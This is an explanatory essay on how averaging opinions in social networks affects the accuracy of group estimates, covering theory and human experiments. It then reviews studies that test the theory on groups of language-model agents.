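For numerical estimates, suppose that each agent's first guess is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average and has variance σ². Averaging leads the group to agree on the mean of these guesses, weighted by social power. The variance of the error in the agreed estimate is

σ² × (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_N²)

Because the powers add up to 1, this sum is at least the square of the largest power and at most the largest power itself, so it shrinks to zero exactly when the largest power does. A large group that averages will therefore agree on the truth if and only if the power of its most powerful member vanishes as the group grows. Golub and Jackson (2010) prove this in a more general setting, where some agents' guesses may be better than others', in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*.

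The inverse of this sum is the number of independent guesses whose simple average would be as accurate as the group's agreed estimate. Under copying, the same inverse was N_eff, the effective group size that determined the consensus time.

Suppose a hub has 100 followers who are linked only to the hub, and everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and each of their contacts' opinions. Each agent's power is then proportional to the number of opinions they hear, including their own, which is 101 for the hub and 2 for each follower. The hub's power is 101/301, or about 0.34, and each follower's is 2/301. The squares of the powers add up to 0.117, compared with 1/101 for a plain average of all 101 guesses, so the error variance is about 12 times as large. The agreed estimate is about as good as a plain average of eight or nine guesses.

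Adding followers barely makes the agreed answer more accurate, because the hub's power approaches one third as the group grows. With a million followers, the typical error is still a third of a single person's.

Golub and Jackson show that when links run both ways and people weight their contacts equally, this kind of popularity is the only obstacle to accuracy. A large group is accurate unless somebody has a share of all the links that does not shrink as the group grows. Power depends on the share of links rather than the number, so someone with 10,000 links in a city of a million where everybody else has ten has only about 0.1% of the power.

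One-way attention can also lead the group to a wrong answer. Suppose that everyone in a very large population gives 1% of their attention to the same columnist. If she gives no weight to her own opinion and spreads her attention evenly over everybody else, her power is about 1%. If she gives 99% to her own opinion, it is about 50%. Golub and Jackson's condition fails in both cases, because neither figure falls as the population grows. But the agreed answer includes only about 1% of her error in the first case and about half of it in the second. For a group of fixed size, the size of the largest power is therefore more informative than whether it would shrink to zero as the group grew.

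Golub and Jackson also note that how quickly people agree is unrelated to how accurate they are. People agree after one round whether they all listen only to one person or all listen equally to everybody, but they settle on that person's guess in the first case and on the plain average of everyone's guesses in the second.

Golub and Jackson's condition assumes that everyone starts with a guess. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that when only some agents start with information, the group can lose much of it even in networks that meet the condition. An informed agent's guess gets roughly the weight of the part of the network that it reaches first. Suppose ten people in a thousand are informed and everyone has the same number of links. If nine of the ten sit close together and their guesses reach only 100 people first, the tenth person's guess reaches the other 900 first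 and gets about 90% of the weight. The agreed estimate is then hardly better than that one person's guess.

### Hearing the same thing twice

The hub has too much power because of a specific mistake, which two rounds of averaging are enough to show. After the first round, the hub's opinion is the plain average of all 101 guesses. No weighting of equally good guesses could do better, so the group would lose nothing if the followers now adopted the hub's opinion.

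But when the hub averages again, each follower's opinion is half the follower's own guess and half the hub's original guess. The hub therefore gets its own guess back from all hundred followers, and the weight of that guess in the hub's opinion jumps from 1% to nearly 50%. Further rounds lower it to 34%.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". The bias makes a person's influence depend on their connections as well as their accuracy. Averaging once can be rational. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, people applying Bayes' rule would take a mean of the guesses they hear, with more weight on the more precise ones. They go wrong by keeping the same weights in later rounds.

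According to Golub and Jackson, DeMarzo and colleagues found that this naive process makes the best use of a fixed group's information only if the weights balance exactly, which would hardly ever happen in a real group. Golub and Jackson's result is more hopeful, because a large group can waste much of its information and still come close to the truth. If a thousand people end up only as accurate as a hundred could be, their typical error is still just a tenth of one person's.

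### A crowd that narrowed without improving

The results so far concern agents who average by a fixed rule. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had recorded in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. The researchers paid them for estimates close to the truth. After each round of estimates, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and neither for the remaining two.

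Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the spread within groups but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's estimate. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range, by about one place in the ranking of 12 estimates. Students who saw others' estimates became more confident than those who saw none.

This sounds worse than it is, because individuals did get closer to the truth on average. For any set of estimates,

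average squared individual error = squared error of the mean + variance

If the variance of the guesses falls and the squared error of their mean stays the same, the average squared individual error must fall. Suppose the truth is 12 and three people guess 6, 10 and 14. Their mean is 10, so the squared error of the mean is 4. The variance is 10.7, and the average squared individual error is the sum of the two, 14.7. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the guesses become 8, 10 and 12. The squared error of the mean is still 4, but the variance falls to 2.7 and the average squared individual error falls to 6.7. The truth was inside the range of guesses and is now at its edge, and another step towards the mean would leave it outside.

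The choice of average matters too. A few students guessed far too high, which raised the mean of the first estimates of Switzerland's population density to 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the N estimates, which was 132. Over all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate 77% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary mean.

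But the average that some students saw was the ordinary mean, which pulled their answers upwards. This helped because the geometric mean had started below the truth on every question. Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that the group's error fell slightly, although Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds*, say it rose. On questions that people tend to overestimate, the same pull would make the answers worse.

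In Mavrodiev and Schweitzer's simulations, social influence rarely improves the group's estimate, but this result also depends on where the truth lies relative to the first guesses. They tried three values for the truth, one well above the typical first guess and the others close to it or below. When the agents see only the group's arithmetic mean, their estimates drift upwards, and a large drift can help only with the highest of the three values.

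### Even networks and stars

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) varied the network. They recruited people online and assigned them at random to groups of 40. In 13 groups, everyone had four neighbours. Another 13 were stars, in which one person was linked to the other 39, who had no other links. In eight control groups, people had no contact with each other. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Those in networks then saw their neighbours' average answer and could revise their own twice.

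The table gives the error of the group's mean, as a multiple of the standard deviation of people's first answers.

| Condition | Before | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Here "on the side of the truth" means that the central person's answer lay in the direction the group's mean needed to move. In the even networks, the error of the mean fell in 12 of 13 groups. The average individual error fell further, from 0.99 to 0.76.

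The result in star networks depended on the person in the middle, as the theory predicts. That person was on the helpful side in 30 of the 57 usable cases and on the other side in 27. Weighting the two results by these numbers gives an average fall in error of very roughly 0.05, compared with 0.08 for the even networks. Stars were therefore not much worse on average in this experiment, but they were much riskier.

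A group could avoid the gamble by putting its best member in the centre, but it would have to know who that was. Becker and colleagues found that people who were accurate on one question were hardly more likely than others to be accurate on the next, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.04.

Plain averaging doesn't explain the improvement in even networks, because it leaves the mean unchanged. Becker and colleagues found that people with less accurate answers revised more, even when they were equally far from their neighbours' average (the partial correlation was 0.25). Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 10, 16 and 16, with a mean of 14. If they all move halfway to the mean, it stays at 14. If the accurate person stays put and the other two still move halfway, the mean falls to 13.3. Accurate people have more influence on the result because they revise less, even though nobody knows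 who they are.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how much people resist social influence to correct a crowd's biased estimates. The method relies on stubbornness being a sign of knowledge, which it won't be for questions that make people confident of a wrong answer.

### How much do the two experiments disagree?

The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Everyone in Lorenz and colleagues' groups had access to the same information about everyone else, so these were also even networks, with no star network for comparison. In both experiments the spread fell a lot and the error of the group's estimate fell a little, by about 11% in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Lorenz and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, because they had only 24 results for each condition, each from only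 12 people.

The format of the information probably doesn't explain the difference. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved by similar amounts whether groups saw all the estimates or their average. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes Lorenz and colleagues' result as surprising, because earlier work on the Delphi method had already found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy.

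A shared bias does not necessarily remove the benefit either. Bownds (2019) reproduces the abstract of two web experiments in which Becker, Porter and Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties' supporters tend to err in different directions. Although people saw only estimates from their own side, their answers became more accurate and the two sides moved closer together.

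*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) explains why studies of group discussion have conflicting results by contrasting even and centralised networks. In open conversation, a talkative member can become a centre even if everyone can hear everyone. Discussion should then help or harm depending on which side of the group's mean that member is on. An anonymous exchange of numbers keeps influence more even.

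### When a centre helps

Centola (2022, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*) calls centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*) object that the effect of centralisation depends on the first estimates. They reanalysed four experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues, with 2,885 participants and 687 group estimates. Groups were more likely to improve by interacting when their first estimates had a long upper tail. When the estimates were closer to a bell curve, groups that interacted tended to do worse than groups that did not.

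In their model, the group's estimate is a weighted average of the plain mean and one randomly chosen person's guess. On the population density question, the mean was 2,644, the typical guess was about 130 and the truth was 184. If a typical guesser gets an extra third of the weight, the group's estimate falls to about 1,800, which is closer to the truth. Most people guessed far below the mean on this question, so giving one of them at random extra weight would usually improve the estimate.

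An estimate of 1,800 is still absurd, and the median of the same guesses was 130. Anyone who can collect the guesses would do far better to combine them differently than to appoint a centre.

The result also depends on how one scores errors. Almaatouq and colleagues count how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that other ways of scoring can change the comparison. Sometimes the wildest guesser is in the centre, and then the error is enormous. If everyone's guess comes from the same distribution with a finite variance, unequal weights leave the expected estimate unchanged but increase its variance, so the plain mean always has the lower average squared error. A group that mainly needs to avoid very large errors should therefore prefer equal weights, even where a centre would usually help.

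Their reanalysis of the experiments is also a weaker test of centralisation than the model suggests. It treats every group that interacted, including Becker and colleagues' even networks, as more centralised than every group that did not. It therefore shows when contact helps, but does not directly test whether a star improves on an even network. Even without a centre, people with wild guesses may notice that they are far from everyone else and correct themselves, which would improve the mean most where the upper tail is long.

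### Agreement as evidence

Before anyone talks, we can use the spread of independent guesses to estimate how accurate their average is. With 101 guesses, the average should typically be off by about a tenth of their standard deviation, provided that people do not share a bias. Once the hub and its 100 followers have agreed, there is no spread left to measure, and their answer is typically off by about a third of the original standard deviation. An outsider who takes 101 matching answers for 101 separate confirmations will trust them far too much. The members may do the same, since the students in Lorenz and colleagues' study grew more confident as their answers converged.

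Lorenz and colleagues conclude that it is valuable to collect estimates before people influence one another. A committee can do this by having its members write down their answers before they talk. It can then compare the agreed figure with the median of those answers, and it has a record of how much the members disagreed at first.

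## Groups of language models as a test of the theory

Testing these theories on people is slow and expensive. Elections come years apart, surveys question different people each time, and laboratory groups usually stop after two or three revisions. Some researchers have therefore replaced the people with language models, programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. Each agent is a copy of such a model. Its instructions give it a starting opinion, and in every round it receives its neighbours' latest messages and writes a new one. The researchers choose the network, record every exchange and can repeat the same discussion as often as they like. An agent's opinion here is the position its answers express.

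### Agreement in an unexpected place

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, mostly on random networks. They gave each agent a random starting opinion (for, neutral or against) and told it to give its own previous opinion a weight of 60% or 80% and divide the rest equally among its neighbours. Another language model scored each message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

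In 315 of these discussions, the agents usually came close to agreement. The standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083, compared with about 0.4 at the start. The averaging model predicts that they will settle at the mean of their starting opinions, weighted by social power, but they did not. It predicted the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

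That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because with 20 random starting opinions the weighted mean nearly always falls near the middle of the scale, so the averaging model predicts a roughly neutral outcome almost every time. A better test comes from 150 discussions of Bitcoin and veganism that began with a large majority on one side. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still end up against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay there. On veganism, opinions shifted towards support. Averaging could produce these shifts only if Bitcoin's few opponents and veganism's few supporters happened to have most of the social power.

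But averaging did predict how fast the agents converged. The time they took to halve their disagreement closely followed the usual formula, ln 2 / −ln |λ_2|, where λ_2 is the network's second eigenvalue.

A weak pull towards some fixed opinion would explain both results. Suppose the agents average their opinions in each round and then all move 5% of the way towards an opinion b. In a fully connected group of 20 with self-weights of 80%, disagreement halves every 2.4 rounds, instead of every 2.9 without the pull. But after 80 rounds, less than 2% of the group's original distance from b remains, so its starting opinions hardly matter.

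### Models that seem to average

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more support for the theory. Five copies of a model talked for 20 rounds about an invented subject, "What kind of person is Noah?", and a program scored the tone of each message. The researchers then fitted the influence weights that best predicted each round's scores from the previous round's. Averaging with these weights left a total error of only 0.009 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 1.10 for Mistral Large. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 fell in between. When the instructions also reminded agents of their first opinions, the five models ranked in the same order under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which gives those opinions a lasting weight.

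The test by He and colleagues is much easier to pass than the one by Yazici and colleagues, who took the weights from the instructions and predicted where the group would end up. He and colleagues chose 20 free weights after each discussion to match it one step at a time. Once all five agents agree, any weights that sum to 1 predict that they will keep agreeing, so a group that settles early fits averaging almost automatically, whatever caused the agreement.

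*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the Friedkin–Johnsen model was fitted to early rounds and also predicted later ones. In the paper's examples, however, a stubborn attacker draws the other agents towards a false answer, so the direction of movement may be easy to predict.

### The model's own opinion

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the theory on the same discussions to find out which parts of it matter. Groups of 30 copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The researchers fitted each version to some discussions and tested it on others.

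Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, which could differ between models and topics, improved the predictions most. It cut the error in the group's predicted average opinion by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen3, and also helped with Gemma 3, except on climate change. The fitted weight on agents' first opinions never exceeded 4%, and letting agents listen more to similar neighbours changed the error by a few per cent at most. In several cases, a version in which agents ignored one another predicted best.

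A shared pull has the same effect as a single stubborn agent that everybody hears, and all the others eventually adopt such an agent's opinion on any network. On this reading, the mathematics still holds, but the assumption that the visible agents are the only source of influence is wrong.

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) provides direct evidence that training can create such a pull. When the researchers trained a model further on strongly opinionated statements, the opinion its dialogues settled on shifted to match. Probine and colleagues point out that the wording of the instructions or a bias in the scoring of messages could also contribute to a fitted pull.

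Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, use a model in which each agent can have its own fixed opinion, or anchor. In 90 runs, three agents on a ring spent five rounds revising their probabilities for possible diagnoses. Under averaging or the Friedkin–Johnsen model, no agent's probability for a diagnosis can rise above the highest that any agent gave it at the start. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease exceeded that limit by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. In one run, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

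Pokharel and Dantu argue that the Friedkin–Johnsen model works when an agent's anchor is close to its first answer and fails when the anchor is far from that answer. This could reconcile their results with those of He and colleagues. But including anchors clearly improved predictions of new runs only for Llama, and made them much worse for gpt-oss. The agents might instead have treated a matching diagnosis as new evidence, even though they had all read the same list of symptoms.

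### What happens in a single exchange

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured individual updates instead of inferring them from discussions. Eight small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families judged 45 claims, a third of them true, a third false and a third uncertain. Each model saw a confidence level that it had supposedly just given, then another participant's figure, and answered again. Some exchanges left out the other participant to show how the model's answer changed without that influence. The study included 73,080 exchanges.

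Depending on the model, 22–68% of new answers lay outside the range between the two earlier figures. Where the figures were at least 30 points apart, 5–24% of updates moved away from the other participant. Dhayalkar describes the latter as repulsion, but a pull towards the model's own opinion can have the same effect. Suppose an agent at 0.5 hears 0.2, while its model's own opinion is 0.9. If it gives these opinions weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it moves to

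0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.59

The model has moved away from the other participant and beyond both figures, although it gave the other participant's opinion a positive weight. When Dhayalkar counted only the out-of-range answers that went against the model's own drift, their share fell to 38% for the smallest model and to between 4% and 13% for the others. The models' own drift therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the effect.

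The findings break different parts of the averaging theory:

| Finding | Assumption it breaks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New opinions lie outside the range of those heard | Each new opinion is a mean of the opinions heard | The gap between the extremes can grow |
| Agents move away from the opinion they hear | No influence weight is negative | Contact can increase disagreement |
| An exchange shifts the average of two opinions | Attention given and received balance | The group need not end at its starting mean |
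| Wording changes how far agents move | Weights are constant | The same network and start can lead to different outcomes |

Only the first two threaten the proof of agreement. In live groups of 12 agents, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions grew in 6–26% of rounds, which never happens under averaging. Agents can still reach agreement while their average shifts. For example, if two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8, and the first moves halfway toward the second while the second moves only a fifth of the way toward the first, they end at 0.5 and 0.68. Their average has risen from 0.5 to 0.59, but they are closer together. Agents whose weights change can also reach agreement, and often do under bounded confidence.

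### Does the network matter?

Dhayalkar also simulated groups of 10,000 agents on 27 networks. These agents followed rules fitted to the measured exchanges, because running so many live models would have cost too much. The network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the group's final average opinion.

Averaging would give much the same result, because a large group with random starting opinions ends near its starting mean on almost any network. The small effect of the starting mean is more informative. If agents had moved halfway towards each opinion they heard, a little under two thirds of any difference in starting means would have remained, even with the stubborn agents that Dhayalkar included in most runs. Almost none remained for three of the models, and between 17% and 49% remained for four others.

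*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) reports a clear effect of the network. In the study, 100 agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace every part. When half the agents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed at the start, copies of Llama 3.2 3B soon moved towards agreement if the two camps had many links between them. If agents were linked mainly within their own camp, opinions changed slowly and stayed fragmented. Copies of Gemma 3 4B kept their starting opinions on every network unless the researchers told them how opinion was divided among their neighbours.

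The rules of the debate may explain why the network mattered here. Two agents with the same opinion could not change it, so a like-minded group could not drift towards its model's own view, whereas Dhayalkar's agents could drift at every meeting. Dhayalkar also varied the average starting opinion, but not whether like-minded agents started next to each other.

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the network and the weight agents gave to their own answers (self-weight). Groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. With GPT-4o and a self-weight of 0.75, increasing each agent's neighbours from two to six shortened the average time to agreement from 5.1 rounds to 3.4 and raised accuracy from 79% to 85%. With six neighbours and a self-weight of zero, accuracy was only 74%. Denser networks and lower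 self-weights also led agents to give more wrong answers with high confidence.

Han and colleagues imposed the formula that combined the answers, so their experiment does not test whether language models average answers on their own. The formula also mixes up the effects of the setting and the number of neighbours. At a setting of 0.75, an agent's own answer carries 60% of the weight when it has two equally confident neighbours, but only 33% when it has six. At a setting of 1, the formula gives neighbours' answers no weight, yet groups still agreed within a few rounds, probably because agents read their neighbours' reports before answering.

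### When no answer has an advantage

The theory does better when the models have little reason to prefer any answer. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) tested groups of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 copies that had to name an object using made-up labels, with no reward for any choice. At each step, one agent stated a label and another added it to its memory. With N agents, the number of steps until agreement grew roughly as N², or N rounds of N steps each, as it does in the voter model.

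Even a tiny preference can decide the outcome in a large group. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. Suppose that speakers multiply the odds of stating one label by e^h, and that listeners move a fraction α of the way towards each label they hear. From an even start, Tanaka's approximation gives the favoured label a chance of

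1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

With h = 0.01 and α = 0.2, an undecided speaker states the favoured label 50.25% of the time. That label wins in about 60% of groups of eight and more than 99% of groups of a hundred. The robot swarms that copied single neighbours similarly became more accurate as they grew, but here the favoured label is no better than the other.

### How the studies measured opinions

| Study | Subject | Source of the numbers |
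|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | Debated topics | Another language model scored each message |
| He and colleagues | An invented person | A program scored the tone of each message |
| Probine and colleagues | Political topics | A program compared each message with texts for and against |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Medical diagnoses | The agents stated probabilities |
| Dhayalkar | Factual claims | The probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers |

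The subject discussed may explain much of the conflict over averaging. A model has probably learned a view on vaccines but not on an invented person named Noah, so the other agents' opinions can influence it more when the discussion is about Noah. He et al. chose Noah for this reason.

Their scoring method suits that subject but would mislead on others. For example, a message that calls meat-eating cruel is negative in tone but supports veganism. Dhayalkar's method avoids both scoring text and the random variation in what a model writes. But it reduces an opinion to one number and leaves out the arguments that agents exchange in a real discussion.

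Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the prediction is. In Dhayalkar's live groups, averaging was reasonably accurate one step ahead but often wrong about the final opinion. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same models discuss both invented and familiar subjects, fixing the weights in advance and predicting the final opinions in both cases.

### Stronger models and people

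The measured weights and drifts may not apply to today's strongest models. Dhayalkar's models had at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the strongest current models have. The other studies included larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek V3, but the newest model in any of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its copies only played the naming game.

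Model size alone also does not predict how a group will behave. Dhayalkar tested groups on two false claims, that people use only 10% of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Groups based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 usually became confident that these claims were true, while those based on the 3-billion version rejected them. A stronger model that has learned the facts might move its group towards the right answer, but the group's accuracy would then come from what each copy had already learned, not from the discussion. Researchers could check this by asking a single copy to reconsider its answer several times without input from other copies.

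The results are also weak evidence about people. Unlike human strangers, copies of one model have a reason to agree because they share learned opinions. Groups that mix different models are more comparable to groups of people. Han and colleagues found that groups combining GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o took longer to agree than groups of identical copies.
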